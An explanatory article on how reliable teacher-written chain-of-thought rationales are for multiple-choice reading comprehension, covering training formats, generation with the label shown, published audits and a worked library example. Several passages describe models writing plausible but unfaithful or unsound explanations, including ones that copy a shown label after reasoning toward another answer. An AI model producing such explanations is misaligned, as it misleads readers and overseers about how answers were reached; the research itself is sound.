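# Chain-of-Thought Rationales for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension: How Reliable They Are and What Their Errors Do to Fine-Tuned Models

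## The task, the rationale and what reliability means

In multiple-choice reading comprehension, a reader answers a question about a passage by choosing from a few options, one of which is correct. Examiners have long set such questions to people. Researchers also set them to language models, partly to measure how well the models read and partly to train them. Training requires at least the passage, the question, the options and a label, which is the correct option as the dataset records it. Many developers add a rationale, which explains in ordinary language how the passage and the question lead to the answer. Another language model usually writes the rationale, and it can explain a correct answer badly. Few experiments on this task have measured how often that happens or how it affects models trained on these rationales.

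Four datasets illustrate the range, and each offers four options per question. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) has 97,687 questions from the English exams of Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Its passages run from news stories to advertisements, and its questions test general comprehension with a fair amount of inference. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) has 6,138 questions on short arguments, most of them from the GMAT and LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. They test logical reasoning, such as finding a flaw or a hidden assumption. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) has 8,678 questions from China's civil service exam, which require the reader to deduce what follows from a short set of facts. *Cosmos QA* (Huang, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) has 35,588 questions on passages from personal blogs, and they test common sense about causes and effects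 that the blogger left unstated.

ReClor has labels but no rationales, so *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) had to leave the explanation field empty when it converted the dataset to a common format. Yu and colleagues wrote out the human reasoning for two sample questions, which is too few to train on. Anyone who wants rationales at scale has to have people write them or a model generate them.

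### Why developers train on rationales

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. The developer supplies inputs paired with target texts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that each target becomes more probable given its input. Usually a large model, the teacher, writes the rationales, and a smaller one, the student, trains on them. Developers differ in whether they show the teacher the label before it writes.

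Training on rationales is attractive because a label is a single letter and carries no information about which sentences of the passage mattered. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fine-tuning on step-by-step rationales, commonly called "chain of thought", describes the aim as teaching a model how to think as well as what to answer. It also lists two other benefits, better results on complex tasks and output that people can inspect. According to *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025), small models have a particular need for this training because they often struggle to produce useful reasoning when prompted, but they can learn from reasoning written by a larger model.

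How much a rationale helps probably depends on the question. Solving a mathematics problem depends on working through the steps, but Shi and colleagues point out that many language-understanding questions need only the right piece of the text. RACE contains many questions that require reasoning and many that don't. Crowdworkers sorted 500 of them for Lai and colleagues, and found that 35% needed only word matching or recognizing a paraphrase, while 59.2% needed inference from one or more sentences.

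### An invented example

The following passage, question and rationales are inventions, made up to show what can go wrong.

> Until March, the Harrow Street library closed at six every day. Since then it has stayed open until nine on Thursdays. Thursday loans have risen by a third, and loans on other days have not changed. Most of the people who borrow after six on Thursdays told staff that they had never used the library before, because they were at work until it closed.
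>
> Which conclusion does the passage best support?
>
> A. Regular borrowers have moved their visits to Thursday evenings.
>
> B. The later closing time has brought in new borrowers.
>
> C. The library now lends more on Thursdays than on any other day.
>
> D. Closing at nine every day would raise loans by a third on every day.

The label is B. A sound rationale might run like this:

> Thursday loans rose after the library began to close at nine. Most of the people who borrow after six had never used the library before, and they give their working hours as the reason. The later closing time has therefore brought in new borrowers. Loans on other days would have fallen if regular borrowers had moved to Thursday evenings, but they did not, so A is wrong. The passage gives the rise on Thursdays but no totals for any day, so C may or may not be true. The passage doesn't mention late closing on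 other days, so D is a guess. The answer is B.

And here is a flawed one that ends in the same place:

> The library stayed open later because residents had asked for evening hours. Thursday loans then rose by a third, which shows that the later closing time has brought in new borrowers. Option A is wrong because loans on the other days fell. Options C and D do not appear in the passage. The answer is B.

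### Four senses of "reliable"

People who call a rationale reliable can mean that its final answer is right, that the passage supports its claims, that its steps justify the chosen option over the others, or that its text helps a student learn. The flawed rationale is certain to be reliable only in the first sense.

Answers are the easiest part to check, because checking them requires only the label, but they are weak evidence about the rest. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that quite different processes can produce the same answer, including memory of the test item and dataset-specific shortcuts. Multiple choice makes shortcuts easy. Yu and colleagues trained models on ReClor's options alone, without passage or question, and the models still got enough test items right for the researchers to separate these into an "EASY" set. On Cosmos QA, Huang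 and colleagues' options-only model scored 40.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

A correct answer does not guarantee that the rationale before it is valid. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey, cites a benchmark in which invalid reasoning accompanied correct answers at rates of up to 51.8%, though that benchmark tests olympiad mathematics, not reading. Answer scores are also becoming less useful for distinguishing strong models. *HyperLogic* (2026) reports that three frontier models scored within three points of one another on five of seven existing reasoning benchmarks.

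The passage does not support two sentences of the flawed rationale. The claim that residents asked for evening hours is a plausible detail that the rationale's author made up. The claim that loans fell on other days is worse because it contradicts the passage. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call support from the passage factuality; Lee and Hockenmaier call it groundedness. In one of Ye and Durrett's cases, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote that a manga series had 64 chapters. In the passage, that series had 24 chapters and a different series had 64.

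If an editor deletes both false sentences, the main evidence left is that Thursday loans rose by a third. This is true, but it fits A as well as B, because regular borrowers switching to Thursdays would also raise Thursday loans. The rationale leaves out the fact that decides between the two options, which is that most evening borrowers had never used the library before. So a rationale can contain only true statements and still fail to justify its answer.

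Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, split this requirement into two criteria when they paid people to write rationales for ReClor options. A rationale had to be specific, supporting its own option and no other, and necessary, so that the verdict on the option depended on it. They tested specificity by showing a different worker one rationale and all four options and asking which option it supported. A worker who saw only the rationale "Thursday loans rose by a third" could reasonably have matched it to A. They kept 3,828 of the 4,800 rationales.

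A four-option question also calls for three eliminations, or reasons why particular options are wrong. The flawed rationale handles these badly. If loans on the other days had really fallen, that would have been evidence *for* option A. C and D do not appear in the passage, but neither does B, at least not in those words.

A rationale can also fail by stating correct facts but drawing a conclusion that does not follow from them. Ye and Durrett call this a lack of consistency. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, InstructGPT gave their correct birth years, 1835 and 1808, but answered Atzerodt.

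Whether a text helps a student learn is a different kind of question, because nobody can answer it just by reading the text. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) formally defines an explanation's value as how much it improves a student's ability to predict the teacher's outputs, when the student has explanations during training but not at test time. Help might also mean higher accuracy on new questions or better calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

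We can only guess how the library item would affect a student model. A student trained on many rationales like the flawed one might learn to treat any rise in loans as a sign of new borrowers. It would then choose B instead of the correct answer, A, for a passage in which Thursday loans rose, loans on other days fell and the staff recognised everyone who came in the evening. Or it might learn the useful link between late closing and new borrowers and not the bad steps.

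In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), students trained on verifiably correct reasoning counterintuitively had the lowest final accuracy, below students trained on the raw output of the reasoning model R1 or on summaries of that output. The experiment used three question-answering datasets, none of them among the four above. Even a student that writes correct reasoning may not use it. On one of the three datasets, a small Llama model followed correct reasoning with a wrong answer in as many as 94.76% of cases.

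### Soundness and faithfulness

A rationale is sound when the passage supports its claims and its steps justify the chosen option over the others. Anyone with the passage can check this without knowing who or what wrote the rationale. Faithfulness, by contrast, is whether the rationale reflects how the model that wrote it reached its answer.

A rationale can be sound or faithful without being both. A model might choose B because modestly worded options tend to be correct in exams, and then write the rationale above, which would be sound but unfaithful. Another model might misread the passage, base its answer on the belief that loans fell on other days, and write exactly that. Its rationale would be faithful, but its reasoning would be unsound. Nwadike and colleagues make the same distinction, but call the soundness of the steps "validity".

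A third property, plausibility, is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader. People easily mistake it for either of the other two. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who reads a model's explanation for predicting that someone will reoffend and takes it for the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A hurried reader would probably find the flawed library rationale plausible.

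Soundness is easier to establish than faithfulness because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on indirect signs. Nwadike and colleagues describe one such test, in which researchers change a step that should affect the answer and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written steps are weak evidence about what produced the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trained models to do better on one faithfulness measure and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to others, which suggests that the measures capture different things.

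The original papers use "faithfulness" in different senses. Shi and colleagues use it for rationales that reflect the input text and the label, which is close to soundness, and Lee and Hockenmaier document both usages. For training data, soundness is usually what matters. A teacher that saw the label before writing its rationale did not have to work out the answer, so there may be no earlier reasoning for the rationale to be faithful to.

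### Three training formats

Let *x* stand for the passage, question and options, *r* for the rationale and *y* for the label. Developers commonly arrange them in one of three ways.

| Format | Target during training | What the student must write at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | *y* | The answer |
| Rationale-first | *r*, then *y* | The whole rationale, then the answer |
| Answer-first | *y*, then *r* | The answer; the rationale is optional |

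For the library question, the label-only target is the letter B. The rationale-first target is the full explanation followed by B, and the answer-first target is B followed by the explanation. Shi and colleagues call the last two "Reason" and "Explain", and Chen and colleagues call them pre-thinking and post-thinking. In a multi-task variant, the student learns to produce the label and the rationale as separate outputs.

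All three formats normally use the same loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a target made of tokens (words or pieces of words) *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, it is

L = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ₖ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁),

the average penalty for giving low probability to each token in turn. Every token counts equally. The sound rationale above has about a hundred words and the label has one letter, so nearly all of the loss comes from the rationale. Shi and colleagues worry that a student under this loss learns too little about the label itself.

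Order matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each token depends only on what came before. A rationale-first student writes its own explanation of a new passage, then uses it to answer the question. This lets it break a hard question into parts, but it also lets a small early mistake grow, which Chen and colleagues call error accumulation. If the student writes that loans fell on other days, it conditions on that sentence when it picks a letter.

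An answer-first student gives its answer before its explanation, so bad rationales can affect the answer only through their influence on the student's weights during training. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) note in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* that such a student can skip the explanation at test time, which makes it faster to run. In a rationale-first student, bad rationales can do harm both through the weights and through the text the student generates before answering at test time.

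## How the rationales are written

Rationale-first and answer-first training both need a rationale for each training question. Developers can pay people to write the rationales or have a teacher model generate them. In answer-shown generation, the teacher sees each question with its label and explains the label. In answer-hidden generation, the teacher answers the question without seeing the label, and developers discard the attempts that end in the wrong option. Many projects combine the two generation methods. For all these methods, the routine checks cover the answer or the format of the text, and seldom the reasoning.

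### People

Human-written rationales are scarce. Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) found in *The CoT Collection* that most work on fine-tuning with rationales used only nine public datasets. They attributed this to the difficulty of gathering rationales from people.

Paying people to write rationales doesn't guarantee good ones either. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) looked at crowd-written explanations for CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of common sense that has no passages. One explanation, about rivers flowing through valleys, appeared word for word more than 400 times, and "This word was most relevant" appeared more than 150 times. Zelikman and colleagues then asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 74% more likely to prefer the output of a fine-tuned six-billion-parameter model to the human explanations. Zelikman and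 colleagues took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales from people, not as evidence that their model wrote as well as a person can.

For the library question, a worker in a hurry might write "The other options make no sense", which is true but would probably teach a student nothing. Kawabata and Sugawara's specificity test would filter it out, but it requires paying a second person.

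### A teacher that sees the label

Generating rationales with the answer shown takes little work. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini an instruction and its correct response, and asked for "a concise summary of the reasoning steps" that lead from one to the other. It told the model to start with "Okay," so that the result would look like someone thinking aloud. Two attempts produced a usable trace for 2,408 of 2,674 examples, which were general instructions rather than reading questions. The only check the paper describes is that the trace was valid and not empty.

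The CoT Collection is much larger, and Kim and colleagues documented it in more detail. They started from the Flan Collection, a set of 1,836 language tasks, and kept 1,060. A "task" here is one prompt wording applied to one dataset, so there are fewer datasets than tasks. They dropped tasks with long outputs. They also dropped sentiment analysis, sentence completion and a few others, because early trials gave very short and uninformative rationales.

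Next, Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks into 26 families, such as multiple-choice questions or dialogue, and three of them wrote the demonstrations. For each of 136 sample items, two people each wrote a rationale and the third chose between them. Each family had six to eight demonstrations, which gave the question, then the answer, then the rationale. To get a new rationale, they put the family's demonstrations in a prompt, added a new question and its labeled answer, and had OpenAI's Codex write the rationale. They chose Codex largely because it was free for researchers. They generated five rationales per item, and 1.84 million passed the filters.

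Putting the label before the rationale was crucial to the quality of the text. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the model can then concentrate on explaining the answer instead of solving the task. That is plausible for a 2023 teacher model, but it also implies that the label should help less as teachers improve. *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (Wang, Jian and Yang, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 answered 58.2% of ReClor's test questions correctly and GPT-4o 89.3%, so GPT-4o has much less to gain from seeing the label.

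The demonstrations also set the pattern for what a rationale contains. Kim and colleagues print eight for one of the multiple-choice families, and only two give reasons against the other options. One of the two, about a conversation between a man and a woman, rules out "doctor and patient" and "brother and sister" before choosing "friends". One of the other six, about an injured ice hockey player, explains why the right option fits and never mentions the other three. Codex therefore had examples of both kinds to copy, and nothing in the prompt required it to rule out the other options.

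Kim and colleagues then filtered out rationales that did not contain the label, exceeded 512 tokens when combined with the answer, duplicated earlier rationales, or contained repeated sentences. Codex, which OpenAI built to write programs, often started writing code after finishing an explanation, so they also screened for strings that tend to open a block of code.

The first of these checks is the answer-mention filter, which rejects rationales that don't contain the answer. Kim and colleagues concede that such rationales aren't necessarily bad, but they found the filter effective against inconsistent ones. In their example, Codex got the algebra wrong when solving 690*c* + 14495 = −4825 and arrived at about −14.02 instead of −28. The filter caught the error because −28 never appeared in the rationale. They note that such failures occurred mostly in mathematics datasets.

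These filters are less suited to multiple-choice reading comprehension, because the label is already in the list of options and a rationale can mention it without having reached it by reasoning. The flawed library rationale names B, is short, resembles no other and doesn't repeat itself, so it would pass all of them. A stricter version that searched for the full wording of option B would do worse. It would keep the flawed rationale, which contains the unbroken phrase "the later closing time has brought in new borrowers", and discard the sound one, which has "therefore" in the middle of that phrase. Errors did get through in practice, since some of the samples that Kim and colleagues chose to print contain them.

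### What the label does to the text

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of the label directly in October 2025, while building a Chinese collection of 252,507 rationales for language-understanding tasks. Their teacher model was Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo. They sampled 100 rationales (50 according to their appendix) written under different prompts, and two annotators scored them from 1 to 5 on conciseness, comprehensiveness, logical coherence, diversity, and faithfulness to the text and the label. The items came from sentiment, paraphrase and stance datasets and from C3, a set of multiple-choice questions on Chinese passages.

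Adding the label made the rationales fuller and more fluent, and raised their rated quality significantly. Without it, the teacher tended to write a brief rationale with one logical step and sometimes reached the wrong answer. Including eight worked examples as well as the label made the text long and rigid, so Shi and colleagues left examples out of their final prompts, whereas Kim and colleagues had included them with an older teacher. Written criteria for each label made the rationales more thorough but also more alike, and Shi and colleagues used the criteria for only a fifth of the samples.

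The benefit depends on the label being right. One item asked whether "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" mean the same thing, which they do. When Shi and colleagues gave the teacher the wrong label, "unmatched", it wrote that both questions ask for the meaning of a word, then said that a more precise expression might be needed in a broader context and concluded that they don't match. Annotators criticized such text for redundancy, incoherence and misreading. Shi and colleagues had cleaned their labels beforehand by having three models vote on each item and people review cases where the vote disagreed with the dataset.

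I would not read the comparison as a clean win for answer-shown generation. -->

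## What readers find when they check the rationales

Kim and colleagues print eight rationales from the CoT Collection and say they were not cherry-picked. All eight end with the labeled answer, but five contain a mistake.

One of the eight rationales is for a four-option question about a one-sentence passage, in which a man watches someone perform a triple loop and suspects that she has been sneaking off to fly. The question asks what a triple loop is, and the labeled answer is D, a feat that involves three loops in the air. Codex, the teacher, explained this correctly but ended with "Since this is what A means, D should be chosen". Option A is "None of the above choices". Codex also wrote that the flyer was in an aircraft, which the passage does not mention, and gave no reason to reject options B and C.

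The answer-mention filter splits a rationale at the spaces and looks for the answer label. This rationale passed because it contains the label, D. The filter would be even weaker for a question whose label was A. The rationale here begins with the word "A", so it would have passed on its first word.

Two more samples involve removing duplicates. In one, Codex had to remove repeated characters from "nXnGFzHFYudOiHyWLZXQfpw". Four letters occur twice, and the label is four characters shorter than the input. Codex wrote that the string had no duplicates and that the output would match the input, but then gave the shorter string. In the other, the input was the list 3, 5, 1, 0, 3 and the label was 5, 1, 0. Codex wrote that one of the 3s should stay, but then gave a list with no 3.

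In both cases the reasoning leads to one answer but the rationale ends with another, which Codex presumably copied from the label. If Codex had not seen the label, the same reasoning would probably have ended in a wrong answer. An answer-match filter, which keeps a rationale only if its final answer matches the label, would then have discarded it, but the filter can't catch such errors when the teacher sees the label and copies it.

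Another question is who nominated Stephen Breyer, the US Supreme Court justice. Codex correctly named Bill Clinton, then added that the answer was still valid although the nomination did not happen in 1998 or 1999, years that have nothing to do with the question. The last flawed sample has a passage on keeping a phone cool in the car by mounting it on a dashboard vent. The question is whether the same advice holds for a phone and a tablet, and the label is "It's impossible to say". Codex gave one good reason, that the passage does not cover tablets, and one false reason, that it doesn't specify whether the air conditioning is in a car or a home.

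### Flaws in the demonstrations

Codex was imitating rationales that people had written, and some of those have similar faults. Each of them had already beaten a rival version.

One demonstration uses the sentence "Skylar had stopped breathing but Lee held Skylar's arms anyway, in vain." The question is what Lee wants to do next, and the labeled answer is to beg the doctors to try again. In the rationale, the writer infers that Skylar has received medical attention, but the sentence mentions no doctor or hospital. The doctors appear only in the label, so the writer seems to have reasoned backwards from the answer, which people can do too. The writer also rejects the option "bring Skylar back" on the grounds that it would not address the medical emergency. If the phrase means reviving Skylar, it would address the emergency directly.

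In the demonstration about a man and a woman discussing his sister, the rationale rules out "brother and sister" because the man is talking about his sister. But the woman could be another of his sisters. A better reason is that he says "my sister, Lucy", which would be an odd way to mention Lucy to another sister.

In a third demonstration, the question is why a troublemaker would sneak a smoke at school. The answer is "smokers traditionally use school bathrooms", and the rationale repeats those words after "Here's the rationale". When the answer is itself a reason, there is little left to explain, so leaving such items out might have been better.

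Two of the demonstrations for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contain plain errors. In one, foxes are attacking the chickens and the speaker says, "I shall have to guard them." The question is whether the speaker will have to guard the foxes. The label is no, because "them" means the chickens. According to the rationale, "them" means the foxes, which would make the answer yes. The other demonstration is about the docking of the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 4 and Soyuz 5 in 1969, and its rationale relies on each craft having two cosmonauts on board. The passage gives no crew numbers, and in fact one craft had one cosmonaut and the other had three.

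A mistake in a demonstration may matter more than a mistake in a single training rationale, because the prompt to Codex contained the same few demonstrations for every item in a family of tasks.

### Types of failure

These examples fall into a handful of types, and one rationale can belong to several.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong option letter | Triple loop: the explanation fits D, but the rationale attributes it to A |
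| Claim absent from the passage | Skylar: medical attention |
| Contradiction of the passage | Phone mount: no indication whether the air conditioning is in a car |
| Contradiction within the rationale | String: no duplicates, yet a shorter output |
| Restated answer | Troublemaker: the answer again, and nothing else |
| Irrelevant material | Breyer: the years 1998 and 1999 |
| Weak elimination | Conversation: the woman is not his sister because he is talking about his sister |
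| Missing elimination | Triple loop: no reason against B or C |

Every rationale in the table contains its label, so the answer-mention filter would pass them all.

Printed examples show that such errors exist, but not how common they are. Eight samples are far too few to estimate a rate, and people, not Codex, wrote the demonstrations. Someone would have to read a larger sample and count the errors.

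### Error rates in human audits

The audit closest to multiple-choice reading comprehension was a by-product of other work. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, developed automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning and needed rationales with known errors to test them on. They had GPT-3 write 195 rationales for Cosmos QA, the four-option questions about personal blogs. They also had it write 209 for a SemEval dataset of questions about everyday activities, such as changing a light bulb. Five expert annotators then went through the rationales and marked the errors step by step. These are the most frequent types:

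| Error | Meaning | Cosmos QA (195) | SemEval (209) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Leaves out information needed to reach the answer | 99 (51%) | 67 (32%) |
| Coherency | Steps conflict, or a conclusion lacks support | 48 (25%) | 17 (8%) |
| Factuality | Contradicts the passage | 44 (23%) | 31 (15%) |
| Commonsense | Gets general knowledge wrong | 18 (9%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Redundancy | True but not needed | 15 (8%) | 19 (9%) |
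| Hallucination | Adds something irrelevant or wrong | 9 (5%) | 2 (1%) |

The rows can't be added up because one rationale can have several errors, but at least half of the Cosmos QA rationales had at least one. The most common error was an omission. A reader who only checks each sentence against the passage can miss an omission, as in the library example.

These rates probably overstate the problem in current training data. GPT-3 is an old model, and the counts cover all of its rationales, including any that ended in the wrong option, which developers who filter on the answer would have removed. The prompts also had flaws. In one worked example for another dataset, salsa di pomodoro, an Italian tomato sauce, "is made of peppers".

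For training data, it matters more how often a *right* answer comes with bad reasoning. Ye and Durrett do not report this rate directly, but it can be calculated from their figures. They checked InstructGPT's explanations for 250 questions from Adversarial HotpotQA, where each question comes with two relevant paragraphs and two decoys and asks for a short answer, with no options. When the model wrote its explanation first, 62.0% of the answers were right and 79.6% of the explanations were factual, meaning true to the paragraphs. For 80.0% of the questions, either the answer was right and the explanation factual, or the answer was wrong and the explanation was not factual.

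The model gave the right answer to 62.0% of the questions and a factual explanation for 79.6%, and exactly one of the two held for 20%. Adding 62.0 and 79.6 counts the questions with both twice and the questions with only one once, so the share with both is (62.0 + 79.6 − 20.0)/2 = 60.8%. That leaves 1.2% with a right answer and a nonfactual explanation, or 3 of the 155 right answers. Among the 95 wrong answers, 48 had nonfactual explanations. When the model answered first and explained afterwards, the same arithmetic gives nonfactual explanations for 9 of 135 right answers and 68 of 115 wrong ones. On this task, keeping only the right answers would have removed most of the nonfactual explanations.

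A right answer is a less reliable sign of a sound rationale when the question is multiple choice. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had InstructGPT answer questions without seeing the labels. The questions came from Date Understanding, a set of short problems about dates with five or six options each. They read the rationales that ended in the right answer and found that 28% contained an incorrect step or an irrelevant, misleading one.

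Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher can pick the right option despite bad reasoning, because a random guess is right about 17% of the time. But random guessing can't explain most of the 28%. If a teacher that was right about 70% of the time guessed at random whenever it couldn't solve a question, only about a tenth of its right answers would be guesses. In the other cases, the teacher may have made a slip that didn't affect the final choice, or reached a date that was not on the list and picked one that was.

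The two studies also applied different standards. Ye and Durrett checked whether each explanation was true to the text and, separately, whether the answer followed from it, while Ho and colleagues rejected a rationale for any wrong or misleading step. With Ye and Durrett's explanation-first prompts, 3 right answers had nonfactual explanations and 3 did not follow from their explanations, but even together these make up at most 6 of 155, or 4%. Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks, because it is harder to produce a correct short free-form answer by accident than to pick the right option from a list. Multiple-choice reading comprehension provides a passage, as HotpotQA does, but it also provides a list of options.

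The reliability of rationales also depends on how hard the questions are. Ho and colleagues found that when their small student models attempted GSM8K and AQuA, two sets of mathematics problems far too hard for them, even the right answers were usually right only by chance. A developer who filters a weak teacher's output on hard exam questions could run into the same problem.

More recent audits cover other tasks. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), which deals with question answering from supplied evidence, audited 100 unaltered model rationales and found 11 that did not match the evidence. In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), which concerns questions about audio recordings, annotators judged 96% of the initial reasoning traces valid, and 99% of the longer versions that continued them. They also found hallucinations in 13% of the initial traces and 18–19% of the longer ones, so a trace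 can be judged valid and still include something that isn't in the recording.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long real-world conversations, includes the reasoning behind its labels. A model not used to build the benchmark checked all 1,533 items and flagged 443 as seriously questionable. People then read some of the flagged items and confirmed a defect in between half and three quarters of them, depending on the group. If that holds for all the flagged items, 14% to 22% of the benchmark has a defect in the labels or the reasoning. Labels and reasoning failed "at very different rates", so checking the labels would have been a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning.

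The same audit also shows a risk of using models as auditors. Its first instructions misdescribed part of the data, and correcting them removed 305 serious complaints about the rationale alone. *RealCompanion* argues that anyone who publishes reasoning with a dataset should also publish how often that reasoning is bad. For the CoT Collection, Kim and colleagues reported automatic quality scores instead.

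Rationales may have improved a great deal, but the 51% for GPT-3 on Cosmos QA is not directly comparable with these newer figures because it refers to missing steps, which the newer audits did not count separately. The 23% that contradicted the passage is a fairer comparison with the 11 in 100 that did not fit the evidence, though these two figures also come from different tasks.

### Usefulness to people

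In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a rationale helps a person answer a question. Five people answered each question, read a model's rationale, and answered again. The researchers called a rationale useful only if the majority went from wrong to right, not useful if the majority was wrong after reading it, and "unsure" if the majority was right both times.

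The questions came from StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and OpenBookQA, which has multiple-choice science questions. Neither supplies a passage.

| Result | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 18% | 15% |
| Not useful | 35% | 55% |
| Unsure | 47% | 30% |

Joshi and colleagues summarise this as only 20% of rationales being useful, which is also roughly the figure for GPT-3 on StrategyQA. Some of the other 80% were well argued but still didn't count as useful. A rationale can't count as useful if its readers already knew the answer. The models also got only 56% to 67% of the questions right, so many rationales defended a wrong answer, and a persuasive one would have misled people.

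A rationale can also be useful even when it contains factual errors. One rationale that Joshi and colleagues class as useful addresses whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a Black American cultural movement of the 1920s. GPT-3 or one of the smaller models wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The first date is more than two centuries too early, but readers could still infer that the answer was yes.

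A rationale's usefulness was almost unrelated to whether the model had answered correctly. T5-Large, the most accurate of the three models tested, had the largest share of rationales that were not useful on both datasets. Useful rationales also helped people with new questions, such as rewordings of the original or questions that needed similar reasoning, while unhelpful ones could mislead them. Of these experiments, the tests with new questions come closest to what a student model has to do, which is to learn something from one item that applies to the next.

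### How well readers spot bad explanations

Readers who audit rationales can only count the errors they notice. Golovneva and colleagues first tried anonymous crowdworkers but found it hard to get accurate annotations from them, even when paying more than $30 an hour on average. The experts who replaced them took about two and a half minutes per rationale. At that pace, one person would need about 77,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work, to read the 1.84 million rationales in the CoT Collection.

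Readers agree more when the question is narrow. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, two annotators judged whether the evidence supported each of 50 items. They agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). In *Long Listening Thoughts*, annotators chose which of two traces had the better reasoning and agreed half the time, which is no better than chance. An audit that asks people to rate overall quality may therefore measure little more than their tastes.

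Convincing explanations for wrong options are a harder test for readers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) built such a test from QuALITY, a dataset of four-option questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. They reduced each question to the right option and a tempting wrong one. Experienced writers argued for one of the two, picked supporting snippets from the story, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with the passage.

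Judges did worst with the passage alone and best with the passage and the snippets. Adding the arguments to the snippets did not help. A quarter of the workers surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments, but these workers were no more accurate than the rest. The arguments added only about three seconds to the median time per question, so many judges may have barely read them.

In their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reduced the time pressure by giving judges up to five minutes per judgment. They selected the better half of a pool of freelance judges and later showed them counter-arguments as well. The judges still did no better with arguments. They were right 74.8% of the time without them and 72.8% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were also more often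 confidently wrong with arguments, but not when the payment scheme gave them a strong reason to abstain if unsure.

One of the wrong arguments shows why such texts are hard to reject. The question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human captives. The writer had to defend the option that the ship was delivering them to bounty hunters, who appear nowhere in the story. The argument starts from a true detail, that the ship's masters want the captives unharmed, and adds that this is typical of bounty hunters. A reader who checks the quotation will find it in the story, but must still notice that the conclusion doesn't follow.

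People who audit training data have an easier job in some ways because they can read the whole passage and they know the label. But knowing the label probably makes them less suspicious of a rationale that ends with it. Parrish and colleagues did not test that situation.

How a model is trained to argue may also affect how easily others can judge its arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used language models, not people, as judges and reports that they became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. In one comparison, the judges always saw one argument for each answer and no rebuttals. They were more accurate when the arguments came from models trained to beat an opponent than when they came from models trained to persuade the judge without one.

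## Whether models can explain why the other options are wrong

Models may be worse at explaining why an option is wrong than why one is right. This could be a reason, besides the prompts, that some rationales rule out the wrong options weakly or not at all. Several experiments have tested for this weakness.

### Why a reason can fit two options

People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang, 2026) describes a reliable wrong option as one that is relevant to the question and able to mislead the test-taker. *METER* (2026), a benchmark of questions about cause and effect in short paragraphs, uses a model to write four types of wrong options: those that contradict the paragraph, add something it doesn't support, swap cause and effect, or state a fact from the paragraph that has no causal link to the question.

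In the library example, the rise in Thursday loans fits A as well as B, so a rationale that uses it to support B must also explain why A is wrong. "The passage doesn't say so" is a fair objection to C and D, but it is too weak for A because the passage contains evidence against A.

Eliminations matter most when the question asks for a comparison. The library question asks which conclusion the passage *best* supports, and an argument for B alone can't show that B has more support than the other options. Many ReClor questions also ask for comparisons, such as which option most weakens an argument. If only one option could follow from the passage, proving that option would be enough.

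### RULE

Kawabata and Sugawara turned their crowd-written rationales, one for or against each option of 1,200 ReClor questions, into a test called RULE ("rationale understanding for logical reasoning evaluation"). For each option, InstructGPT wrote a subquestion about why that option is right or wrong. The subquestion's answer choices are the workers' rationales for all four options, and the correct choice is the rationale written for that option. If one of the four had failed the earlier specificity check, "None of the above choices" replaced it.

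Three workers tried each subquestion, and Kawabata and Sugawara generally kept those that at least two answered correctly. That left 3,003 subquestions, 785 about right options and 2,218 about wrong ones, covering 943 ReClor questions.

In one item, Trisha wants families to return to traditional values, while Jerod thinks families are good enough already. The right option is that they disagree over whether the family is "adequate as it is". Another option, that they disagree over whether it is "no longer traditional", is wrong because both think families are no longer traditional. A model could easily pick the right option without recognizing that they agree on this.

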